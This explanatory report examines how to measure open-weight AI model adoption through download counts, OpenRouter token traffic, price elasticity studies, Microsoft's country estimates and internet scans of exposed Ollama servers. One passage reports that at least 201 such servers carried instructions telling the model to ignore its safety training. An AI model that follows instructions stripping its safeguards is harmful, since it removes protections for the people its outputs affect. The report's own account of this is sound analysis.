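About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A third of the total went to models with 7 to 9 billion, a size that runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. In Hugging Face's spring report, which covers all kinds of models, the median size of a downloaded model in 2025 was 406 million parameters. A few very large models raised the mean to 20.8 billion. The mean has been growing, but the median has grown little since 2023, when it was 326 million.

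Small models dominate downloads, but a model fetched by a test script counts the same as one that serves a bank's customers. Downloads therefore aren't enough to support the claim in Hugging Face's August report (2026) that small models "still dominate real-world usage".

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. They sort models into seven size classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion. For a model of a given age, they calculate:

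RAM = the model's downloads so far ÷ the downloads that the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The tenth-ranked model of its class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B's RAM, the ratio of the two, is 4.8. Lambert and Brand compare against the tenth-ranked model because one very popular model can raise a class's average about tenfold. By this measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a RAM of about 20 six months after release, did far better for its size than Qwen3.5-4B, even though small models get more downloads in total.

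RAM helps in judging how well a release did, but it can mislead. DeepSeek V3.2's RAM stayed below 1 at every age that Lambert and Brand checked, which would suggest poor adoption. But by 23 May 2026 the model had 16 million downloads and ranked fourth among models above 250 billion parameters, so most of its downloads must have come late. RAM is also calculated from the same download counts, so it can't correct for copies that serve many users.

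According to RAM data in Hugging Face's spring report, the typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion. Small models dominate total downloads partly because developers release so many more of them.

### A worked example: downloads of the largest models

An analyst who wants to know how much of this activity involves near-frontier AI could start with size, since the strongest open-weight models are usually very large. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, as of 23 May 2026:

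| Model | Downloads (millions) | Released |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | By May 2025 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 | By May 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.5 | By May 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 | After May 2025 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11.7 | After May 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 | By May 2025 |
| GLM-5-FP8 | 7.9 | After May 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.2 | By May 2025 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 3.9 | By May 2025 |
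| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 | After May 2025 |

They add up to 119.2 million. That is 5.8% of the 2.04 billion total and 4.0% of the 3 billion total, so 4% to 6% of downloads is a reasonable first estimate.

The upper end is too high because the model counts run to late May, while both totals stop in March. By 23 May, the 70 models on Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists for all seven size classes already had 2.35 billion downloads, so the ten large models account for at most about 5% of all tracked downloads.

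Size is also a poor stand-in for being near the frontier. Six of the ten models came out by the end of May 2025 and were already behind the closed models of the time, so by late May 2026 they were more than a year behind and no longer frontier-adjacent. They account for 79.8 million downloads, two-thirds of the ten models' total. The other four have 39.4 million, or 23.4 million without V3.2, which is a borderline case because it was about six months old and had probably trailed the frontier by several months at release. If only models above 250 billion parameters count, the frontier-adjacent share of tracked downloads is therefore at most 1.7% with V3.2 and 1% without it.

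But some smaller models should count too. Qwen3.5-35B, a medium-sized model from February 2026, had 2.1 million downloads in its first two weeks, more than half of what the 397-billion-parameter version had in about three months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million by May, almost as many as the four newer large models together. Whether it was still within a year of the frontier depends on the test, and counting it would nearly double the estimate. The list also leaves out large models below tenth place. According to Lambert and Brand, DeepSeek has 47% of downloads in this size class, and its five models on the list have 71.3 million. If that share still held in May, the whole class had at least 150 million.

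Frontier-adjacent models probably accounted for a few percent of downloads in spring 2026. A careful analyst would explain which models that figure includes. These models' share of actual use was probably higher, because each copy of a large model tends to serve more people.

### What token traffic adds

Token traffic measures use more directly than downloads do, because a model processes tokens only when someone or something sends it a request. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is a doubling roughly every ten weeks. The total includes both open and closed models.

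Token traffic can't measure how many people use AI, either. If an ordinary chatbot exchange takes 2,000 tokens, 164 trillion tokens a week would be 82 billion exchanges, about ten for every person on Earth. Most of the traffic must come from agents, programs that send a model long chains of requests to complete a task. One of AISI's long network-attack attempts used as many tokens as 50,000 ordinary exchanges. Half of the traffic that OpenRouter has sorted by purpose is programming. Token traffic may rise because more people are using AI or because the same programmers have given their agents longer tasks.

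Large open models account for a few percent of downloads but much of the open-model token traffic on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter for the ten most-used open models. In June 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, both above 250 billion parameters, accounted for up to 75.6% of the tokens. In January 2026, MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released the month before, accounted for 27.2%, with no comparable rise in Hugging Face downloads.

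Meta's Llama shows the opposite pattern. Its share of OpenRouter's open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, yet its Hugging Face downloads grew by about 150 million between September 2025 and March 2026. Some of those downloads may come from automated tests and old software, and others from people running Llama on their own machines. Lambert and Brand's data include only the top ten models, so the zero means only that no Llama model made the list.

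Lambert and Brand argue that the usage data they have correlate strongly with downloads. That holds for the broad comparison between Chinese and American developers. On OpenRouter, Chinese models rose from 2.8% of open-model tokens to over 70% in 14 months, and downloads moved in the same direction. For individual models, such as Llama and MiMo, the two measures can differ completely.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are developers who build applications and want to switch models easily. Zhang and colleagues note that large companies with negotiated contracts and AI developers' own consumer products, such as chatbot apps, are absent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its selection of models and its user base are limited, and because it favours models with no API elsewhere. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that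 OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports across all its own products, which is some evidence that the growth doesn't just reflect the site's rising popularity.

Shares on OpenRouter also go out of date quickly. A leading model typically loses half its share of the site's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Its share of tokens halves in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not decline in translation. Figures from last spring may therefore still be fairly accurate for translation, but are probably out of date for programming.

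The main limit of the token data for estimating use without safeguards is that all OpenRouter traffic passes through a host that could intervene. Use on privately owned machines never appears in this data and may count as only one download, however heavy it is.

| Kind of use | Hugging Face downloads | OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chatbot app | Not counted | Not counted |
| Developer's API | Not counted | Only requests sent through OpenRouter |
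| Third-party host | Perhaps one download for thousands of users | Only requests sent through OpenRouter |
| A person running a model at home | Usually one download, often of a repackaged copy | Not counted |
| An organisation running a model on its own servers | One download, or many if its software fetches the model repeatedly | Not counted |
| Automated software test | Counted, often many times | Not counted |

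### Reading an adoption figure

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that this had taken six months and compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Google and Meta figures came from Hugging Face, but the 3 billion came from an emailed statement by Alibaba. Hugging Face's own report counted 2,045 million for Qwen that year, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. That is still far ahead of Google and Meta, but Alibaba's figure is nearly 50% higher. Some of the difference could be real downloads from ModelScope, but the press reports give no breakdown.

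Even Hugging Face's figure is hard to reconcile with the 942 million downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026. Their count covers only language models and leaves out some download spikes, while Hugging Face's probably includes every kind of Qwen model.

Counting derivatives raises similar problems. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 for Qwen, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August. In the spring, Hugging Face had counted 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. On 30 November it reported more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

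Before quoting a number like these, an analyst should check:

- Who counted, and on which sites. A company's own total may include downloads that no outsider can verify.
- What adds one to the count. It may be every request, or one per user per day. For derivatives, it may be any model with a tag, or only those that people have downloaded more than a few times.
- Which models the total covers. Lambert and Brand's 1,500 language models and the 851,000 models of all kinds in the Longpre study give very different pictures, especially of small models.
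- Whether repackaged copies count, and who gets the credit for them.
- Whether the figure is a running total or a rate. A running total never falls, so an abandoned model can stay near the top for years. Monthly downloads or weekly tokens show what is happening now.
- Whether the method changed between two dates, as it did in the ATOM data in mid-2025. If so, some of the growth may come from the change.
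- What the percentage is a percentage of. "Over 70% of tokens" for Chinese models meant 70% of the traffic to the ten leading open models on one site, with closed models excluded.
- Whether the country is that of the developer or the user.
- How old the models were on the date of the count.
- Whether the other measure agrees. The Artifacts Hub, a site that Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes, lets readers compare Hugging Face and OpenRouter adoption for the most popular models. If a model has heavy traffic and few downloads, its users are probably reaching it through hosts. The opposite pattern could mean self-hosting or automated tests, and an analyst would need other evidence to tell which.

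## Testing whether lower cost is what moves use

Between early 2024 and late 2026, AI output of a fixed quality became much cheaper and traffic on OpenRouter grew sharply. Lower prices probably caused some of that growth. But models also improved, programmers began handing work to agents, and sellers gave some models away, so we can't tell from the two trends alone how much of the growth came from price.

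### How strongly buyers respond to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price that caused it. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million. If the price drops 10%, to $0.90, and the company's use rises 5%, to 105 million, the elasticity is −0.5 and its monthly bill falls from $100 to $94.50. If its use rises 20% instead, the elasticity is −2 and the bill grows to $108. Economists often leave out the minus sign, so an elasticity above 1 means that lower prices raise total spending. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

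For large price changes, new use equals old use multiplied by (old price ÷ new price) raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the price to a quarter doubles use.

An estimate of how price affects use also depends on whose use it counts. When the price of one AI model falls, its use may double because people switch to it from other models, without anyone using AI more. Most estimates for AI measure this switching, but an official who wants to know whether AI is spreading needs to know how much total use grows.

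Several hosts sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so model quality can't explain why customers prefer one host. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to estimate how price affects use, drawing on 32,539 daily records of each host's tokens served, price, speed, and limit on how much text the model could take in. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55, meaning that a 1% lower price went with about 0.55% more use. That estimate is probably too low because better models cost more and attract more use anyway. After allowing for each model's popularity on each day and each host's usual share of it, they got 1.11. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be below or above 1.

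This estimate mostly reflects customers switching between hosts rather than using more AI. Demirer and colleagues expect total demand to respond to price much less than demand for one host does, and conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. Part of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which considers price when it picks a host for customers who don't name one. However, day-to-day price differences can't capture the effect on a company that spends a year deciding whether to use AI, so the long-run effect could be much larger.

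*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This elasticity of about 0.06 has the same bias as Demirer's 0.55, but the comparison does show that a low price alone attracts few customers. Claude Sonnet 4, at about $1.94 per million tokens, had nearly 8,000 times the use of IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which cost under four cents.

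### The pull of capability

Zhang and colleagues put capability and price into one model of demand, fitted to 11,004 weekly records of 261 paid models. In simplified form, it is:

log(model's share ÷ share of everything else) = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × log(price) + other traits

"Everything else" means free versions and the many small models without benchmark scores. A model that is one standard deviation (measured across paid models) more capable than an otherwise identical rival gets about 15 times the rival's share. A model that costs half as much gets 1.6 times the share, and one that costs 90% less gets about five times.

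On these figures, a 90% discount makes up for a model being about 0.6 units less capable. The average capability of the models people use for programming rises by about one unit a year, so a 90% discount is worth nearly seven months of progress. A 50% discount is worth only about two months. After allowing for capability and price, open weights made no reliable difference to a model's share.

The capability estimate is better supported than the price estimate. It changed by only 5% when Zhang and colleagues controlled for each developer's brand and reputation in each quarter, and Epoch AI's index, which uses different tests, gave a result within 11% of it. It also predicts how fast models lose their share in different kinds of work. Capability matters most in programming and least in trivia.

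To measure the effect of price, Zhang and colleagues needed price changes unrelated to quality. They tried using DeepSeek's cheap releases of January 2025, but rivals' list prices barely moved. Their elasticity of 0.69 therefore comes from comparing more expensive models with cheaper ones of similar measured capability. If the more expensive models have advantages that benchmarks don't measure, the true elasticity is higher. Looking only at models whose own price changed gave 0.36, too imprecise to rule out zero. An elasticity below 1 is also odd for a profit-seeking seller, who could raise the price, lose few customers and earn more.

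### A discount that worked as an experiment

OpenAI came closer to a real test in the summer of 2026. It launched three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, and from 27 July to 14 August it sold two of them, Terra and Luna, at half price through OpenRouter. On 30 July it also cut their list prices, and *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* presented the cuts as making high-volume work economical. Terra then cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less. The third model, Sol, stayed at full price until 17 August.

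According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but 1.1-fold for Sol. These increases imply price elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. About three-quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models.

The test has gaps, partly because the half-price offer applied only through OpenRouter, so some customers may have moved their requests there from OpenAI's own API. Rivals lost share, but their token counts still rose slowly, and OpenRouter is growing so fast that it is hard to tell new use from diverted use. In the six days after the offer ended, Terra and Luna handled 1.38 times as many tokens a day as during it, although their prices had gone up. Some developers had presumably built the models into their products by then. Only 32% of the customers who had tried the models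 were still using them, so the remaining traffic came from relatively heavy users.

### Why open models overtook closed ones in 2026

In 2025, open models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability, but Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models still handled 80% of tokens on average, at six times the price. This suggests that price was not the main force behind use that year. In 2026, open models overtook closed models in share of tokens.

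| Date | Open models' share of tokens | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 45% | OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | About 33% | OpenRouter | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 25% | OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 40% | Ten largest labs on OpenRouter | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
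| 2 June 2026 | 69% | Named models in OpenRouter's rankings | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% | Ten largest labs on OpenRouter | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |

The 2026 figures come from outsiders who added up OpenRouter's published counts. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) classifies each lab as open or closed, although some, such as Alibaba and OpenAI, make both kinds of model. The investor Tunguz counted only the models named in the rankings. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the reversal is too large for these counting methods to explain. The "equilibrium" of roughly 30% that Aubakirova and colleagues described in December 2025 lasted only a few months.

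Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that companies were leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones. But the price gap already existed, and Zhu's price index shows no fall in quality-adjusted prices between January and July 2026. A recent price cut therefore probably did not cause the shift.

Improvements in open models match the timing of their growth more closely than price does. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models' share rose around major releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed up afterwards. Even if the discount stays constant, it can start to win customers once the capability gap is small enough. According to the demand estimates, a model that costs 90% less reaches that point when it is about seven months behind. AISI estimated that the lag in hacking skill had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026,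 which would make many open models close enough. Epoch AI's general index shows no such narrowing, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Coding agents probably magnified the change. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to over half during 2025, and that OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, tied Chinese open-weight models' gains to this kind of work. But programmers also adopted cheap closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in large numbers, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in the open share at the end of 2025 to these models. Over half of open models' tokens in 2025 went to role-play and storytelling, but once open models were good enough for programming, they could also compete for OpenRouter's largest and fastest-growing kind of work.

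Free offers inflated some of the figures. Cline and at least one other coding tool gave away MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, which raised its token count. The model also nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark, scoring 80.2% to its 80.8%. A giveaway is an extreme price cut, but it is weak evidence of how many people would pay. An analyst would have to remove free tokens from each month's count to see how much of the reversal was paid use.

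A few large customers may also have caused much of the swing. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter records to April 2026, only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and the typical application sent all its tokens to one. So most customers weren't comparing prices from day to day. If a popular coding agent changes its default model, the open-weight share can jump even if the number of people using AI stays the same.

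### Motives that have little to do with price

Token data leaves out people who run models themselves, so evidence of their reasons has to come from what they write. Lee and colleagues started with 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments on r/LocalLLaMA, from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, chose the relevant topics, and closely read 134 of the most-discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

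Price isn't one of the main motives in their summary, which is unsurprising given the cost of self-hosting. Members wanted control over their models and disliked that hosted ones could change or disappear without warning. Closed models' better performance, including in languages other than English, discouraged people from switching to open ones.

The study can't show how common each motive is. One researcher did all the coding, and the most-discussed posts may overrepresent controversial subjects. Lee and colleagues left out posts that were only about closed models, so they would have missed many people who looked at the cost of self-hosting and decided against it. Their data ends just as DeepSeek-R1 drew a much wider public to open models.

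For ordinary phone users, availability may matter more than price. Microsoft researchers found that DeepSeek's app gained ground in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where US services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. Elsewhere, its popularity often coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. The researchers also credit DeepSeek's lack of a subscription fee, but ChatGPT has a free version too, so that can't explain why people choose DeepSeek where both are available. Free apps haven't closed the gap in AI adoption between countries. In the last quarter of 2025, adoption grew nearly twice as fast in richer countries as in poorer ones.

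Some organisations also want protection against losing a supplier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that governments and companies will invest in open models to avoid depending on a single company for AI. They might pay more for that security, and a price index would not capture that motive.

### How much growth a price fall can explain

OpenRouter's traffic doubled every ten weeks, growing about 36-fold a year. The table applies each elasticity to the 71% yearly fall in the quality-adjusted price and shows how much growth would have to come from other causes.

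| Elasticity | Source | Yearly growth from the price fall | Growth left for other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Aubakirova and colleagues, across models | 1.1 times | 34 times |
| 0.7 | Zhang and colleagues, across models | 2.4 times | 15 times |
| 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues, between hosts | 4 times | 9 times |

Even in the most generous row, lower prices explain less than half of the growth, and that estimate may still be too high because it counts customers switching hosts as new use. The quality-adjusted price also falls partly because models improve. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, which would raise use by about a quarter at an elasticity of 1.11.

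The table's estimates could also be too low. Agents can use millions of tokens on a task, and many of those tasks would make no financial sense at 2024 prices. Some of the growth that seems to come from agents is therefore an indirect effect of cheaper tokens, which short-run elasticities miss. Cheaper tokens probably directly multiplied use on OpenRouter by a factor of one to four each year. Nobody has an equivalent estimate for self-hosting or free phone apps.

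OpenRouter could largely settle whether lower cost increases use by offering a discount to randomly chosen accounts, tracking their total tokens across all models, and counting how many dormant customers came back. Offering the discount in randomly chosen countries would show whether it brings in people who weren't using AI before. To find out whether the extra tokens were new, researchers would have to ask customers what they would otherwise have used, because a company that moved its work from another provider would look like a new user in OpenRouter's records.

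## Locating use by country

Download counts are grouped by the model developer's country, and most of OpenRouter's customers are programmers, so neither source shows where ordinary users live. Microsoft comes closest, with estimates of the share of working-age people (15 to 64) who use generative AI in each of 147 economies. Its January 2026 edition also estimated DeepSeek's share of that use. Microsoft sells a competing chatbot, Copilot, and ClickOrlando reports that Microsoft banned its employees from using DeepSeek. But Microsoft has published its method, so outsiders can check where most of the numbers come from.

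### From Windows logs to a national figure

Microsoft can see which AI sites people visit on Windows computers, unless they have opted out of sharing this data. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, turn these logs into a national figure in four steps:

1. They work out what share of Windows users visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen chatbot. They leave out people who were active for less than 90 minutes in a month.
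2. Where fewer people than average share their data, they mix the country's figure with the global average. If the sharing rate is half the average, the country's own figure counts for half.
3. They multiply the result by a score for how common computers and tablets are, which runs from 10% in the country with the fewest devices per person to 100% in those with the most.
4. They add phone users. If phones produce twice as much web traffic as computers in a country, they assume that twice as many people use AI on phones. Then they subtract the people likely to use both.

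Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and the device score is 40%. Multiplying these gives an estimate that 12% of people use AI on a computer. If phones produce 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, the method adds another 18% for phone use and subtracts about 2% for people counted twice, for a total of 28%.

More than half of that 28% comes from an assumption about phones, which the Windows logs don't cover. The assumption matters most in poorer countries, where more people go online by phone. Misra and colleagues also set a floor of 10% on the device score, which raises the figures for the countries with the fewest computers, because they thought those figures would otherwise be unrealistically low. The method is fairly good for tracking whether use in a country is rising, but weaker for comparing a rich country with a poor one.

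Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put worldwide AI use at 16.3% of working-age people in the second half of 2025. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the figure at 17.8%, and the edition published on 21 September put it at 18.8% for the second quarter. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports second-quarter use of 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap between them has widened in every edition since mid-2025.

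News summaries of these editions need checking against each other. 凤凰网 gives the United Arab Emirates 70.1% for the second quarter of 2026, while the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives it 73.3%. Microsoft's figure for the first quarter was 70.1%, so 凤凰网 probably repeated that earlier figure.

### DeepSeek's share

The newer editions' coverage doesn't update DeepSeek's shares, so the latest country figures date from the end of 2025. Microsoft gives exact shares for only four countries. Multiplying each one by the share of people who use AI at all gives a rough idea of how common DeepSeek is:

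| Country | Working-age people using AI | DeepSeek's share | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0% |

Outside China, the countries where DeepSeek has a large share of AI users have few AI users overall. In France, 44% of working-age people used AI. If 5% of them used DeepSeek, that would be 2.2% of working-age people, not far below the figure for Cuba.

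Microsoft doesn't define "market share", which could mean a share of users, visits or time. The last column is correct only if market share means share of users. Misra and colleagues warn that their data is limited in Russia, Iran and partly China, which are among the countries where DeepSeek is strongest. US services face restrictions in Russia, so people there who reach ChatGPT through software that hides their location might not count as Russian users, which would inflate DeepSeek's share.

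The estimate that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China is probably too high for another reason. The 19 services that Misra and colleagues list include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, but not Moonshot's Kimi or ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. Unless Microsoft has since extended the list, the estimate leaves out some of DeepSeek's main competitors.

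### Africa

For every other country, including all African countries, Microsoft gives DeepSeek's share only as a range on a colour-coded map, such as 11–15% or 16–20%. It estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. News accounts have quoted exact shares for individual African countries, but these disagree, and exact shares can't be worked out from the map's ranges.

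Bright Simons, a Ghanaian entrepreneur and policy analyst, objects that no rigorous measure exists for Africa. Microsoft's method supports his objection, because Misra and colleagues had too little data to estimate AI use separately for 29 African countries. They sorted these countries into four regional groups and gave every country in a group the same figure. Uganda, Ethiopia, Sudan and five of their neighbours all have an estimate of 6.8% for the end of 2025.

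The regional averages produce some odd results. Misra and colleagues also estimate AI use among people with internet access, by dividing each country's figure by the share of its population online. This gives 55% in Burundi, where few people are online, and 22% in Kenya, which has its own estimate. Internet users in Burundi are very unlikely to use AI at more than twice the rate of those in Kenya, so the regional average doesn't fit Burundi.

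Headline figures don't show when a country's number is a regional average. iAfrica, a news site, reported that 10.1% of working-age Nigerians used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 23.1% in South Africa and 14.8% in Egypt. South Africa and Egypt have their own estimates, but Nigeria's figure is probably a regional average, because Microsoft's 2025 tables gave Nigeria exactly the same figure as 11 other West African countries.

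DeepSeek could be popular among African users and still reach few people. A 20% share of AI use in the East African group would be about 1.4% of working-age people. The data can't confirm that figure, because it misses other ways Africans may use DeepSeek's models. Microsoft says that Huawei and others promoted DeepSeek in Africa partly by building it into telecom services. If a phone company runs its own copy, its customers never visit DeepSeek's site and don't appear in the logs. People using products that local developers have built on open-weight models don't appear there either. Munga describes this practice as growing but gives examples rather than counts.

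### China, worked through

China is the best country for a worked example, because Misra and colleagues also published a number of users there. They estimated that 20% of working-age people, or 195 million, were using AI by mid-2025. Dividing 195 million by 0.20 gives a working-age population of about 975 million. From there:

1. 975 million people × 16.3% using AI at the end of 2025 = 159 million AI users.
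2. 159 million × DeepSeek's 89% share = 141 million DeepSeek users.

The estimate of 141 million DeepSeek users could easily be wrong by tens of millions. The 16.3% is an average over a longer period than the 20%, which covers three months after DeepSeek's surge in early 2025. Using 20% instead gives 174 million. If adding Doubao and Kimi lowered DeepSeek's share to 60%, the 141 million would become 95 million.

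Microsoft counts people who visit DeepSeek's own service, where the company can read requests, filter them and close accounts. Its method excludes anyone running a model on their own machine. Whichever figure is right, it would therefore be a mistake to report it as the number of Chinese people using AI without safeguards.

Microsoft blurs the distinction between using a developer's chatbot and running a model's weights independently. It credits DeepSeek's spread partly to the permissive licence on its weights and reasonably warns that open-source systems can spread with limited oversight. But the shares on Microsoft's map measure visits to a chatbot that the developer controls. Someone in Munich who runs an altered Qwen model at home and never visits a chatbot site would count as a non-user of AI.

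### Servers that anyone can see

Self-hosting leaves few public traces, but outsiders can find some self-hosted machines over the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it accept requests from the whole internet. Some people do this on purpose, to reach their model from elsewhere, and others presumably by accident.

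SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet, spent 293 days, mostly in 2025, scanning for such servers. They recorded what each server reported about itself, such as which models it held. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 separate servers (it calls them hosts) in 130 countries, and 7.23 million sightings of them.

These servers weren't all running at once. SentinelOne saw about 63,000 of them (36%) only once. About 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. If the count treats each internet address as a separate server, a home machine whose address changes could be counted several times. The 23,000 is therefore a better estimate of servers in steady use, and the 175,000 is a better estimate of how many people have tried running one.

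China had a little over 30% of the servers, or about 53,000, according to The Hacker News (2026). The article calls this the vast majority, which doesn't match the figure. China had one server for every 3,000 people who use AI there. The next nine countries were the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom.

Only China and Russia are prominent both on this list and among the places where DeepSeek's chatbot is strongest. South Korea is in the top ten for servers, though Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek there. Belarus, Cuba and all African countries are outside the top ten. Self-hosting takes decent hardware and some technical skill, so it makes sense that it would cluster in countries with large technology industries. An official who used DeepSeek's popularity to guess where people run models themselves would mostly look in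 the wrong countries.

The country shares are based on where servers are, and a server's user could be anywhere. Virginia has 18% of the American servers, probably because it has so many cloud data centres, and Beijing has 30% of the Chinese ones. The ranking also gives a server that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared every week, and SentinelOne couldn't classify the network type of 16% to 19% of the servers.

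Other scans agree on some points. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which wasn't limited to Ollama, found 320,012 reachable self-hosted services, with Germany, Japan and Singapore among the prominent locations. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) probed Ollama servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found that their number was growing, that many stayed up, and that they were heavily concentrated in certain networks. Xu and colleagues emphasise servers in commercial data centres, where the provider could fix the problem, while SentinelOne emphasises home connections, where no outside party could. SentinelOne's data supports both readings, since 56% of servers were on fixed-line telecom networks under one classification, but only 32% were on telecom and home networks under another.

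### What the scan can't see

The scan misses everyone who left Ollama's default setting alone, which is probably most people who use it. It also misses people who use other programs, such as LM Studio, and organisations whose servers are behind a firewall. To estimate all self-hosting from the number of reachable servers, an analyst would need to know what fraction of installations is reachable. 175,000 reachable servers would mean 1.75 million installations if the fraction were one in ten, or 17.5 million if it were one in a hundred. Nobody has published a good estimate of the fraction, and it probably differs between countries.

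A reachable server doesn't necessarily lack safeguards. A university might leave a server open by mistake and still have staff rules and activity logs, while a secured home computer may have no supervision at all. SentinelOne found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety training. The true share is higher because SentinelOne could read the instructions on only some servers, but this is the only direct evidence in the scan that anyone had deliberately weakened a model's safeguards.

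The models on these servers were also mostly old or small. The three most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, so they were well over a year behind the frontier when the scan ended. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Few of these servers could have held a model the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released after the scan ended. The scan is good evidence that self-hosting is widespread, but it has very little data on near-frontier models. Repeating it with a breakdown by model release date would help a lot.

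### Which countries require a review

Laws that require reviews differ in whom they cover. Some cover developers of powerful models, while others cover companies that offer chatbots to the public or employers that use AI to screen job applicants. Several countries have also postponed parts of their laws after passing them, so an analyst should check the dates before relying on any list.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them for serious risks since August 2025, whether or not the weights are open. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act requires the supplier to assess the system before selling it and the organisation using it to arrange human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved that year to postpone them, in most cases to December 2027. The Act's duties on users don't apply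 to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service, such as DeepSeek's chatbot, that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt organisations that use generative AI only internally, so a factory running Qwen on its own server needs no approval under them.

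South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks and provide human oversight when they use AI for high-impact purposes such as medical care and lending. The government said it would delay fines for at least a year.

The United States has no general federal requirement. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't regulate their customers. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have made companies assess AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but legislators postponed it to June 2026 while they argued over a narrower version.

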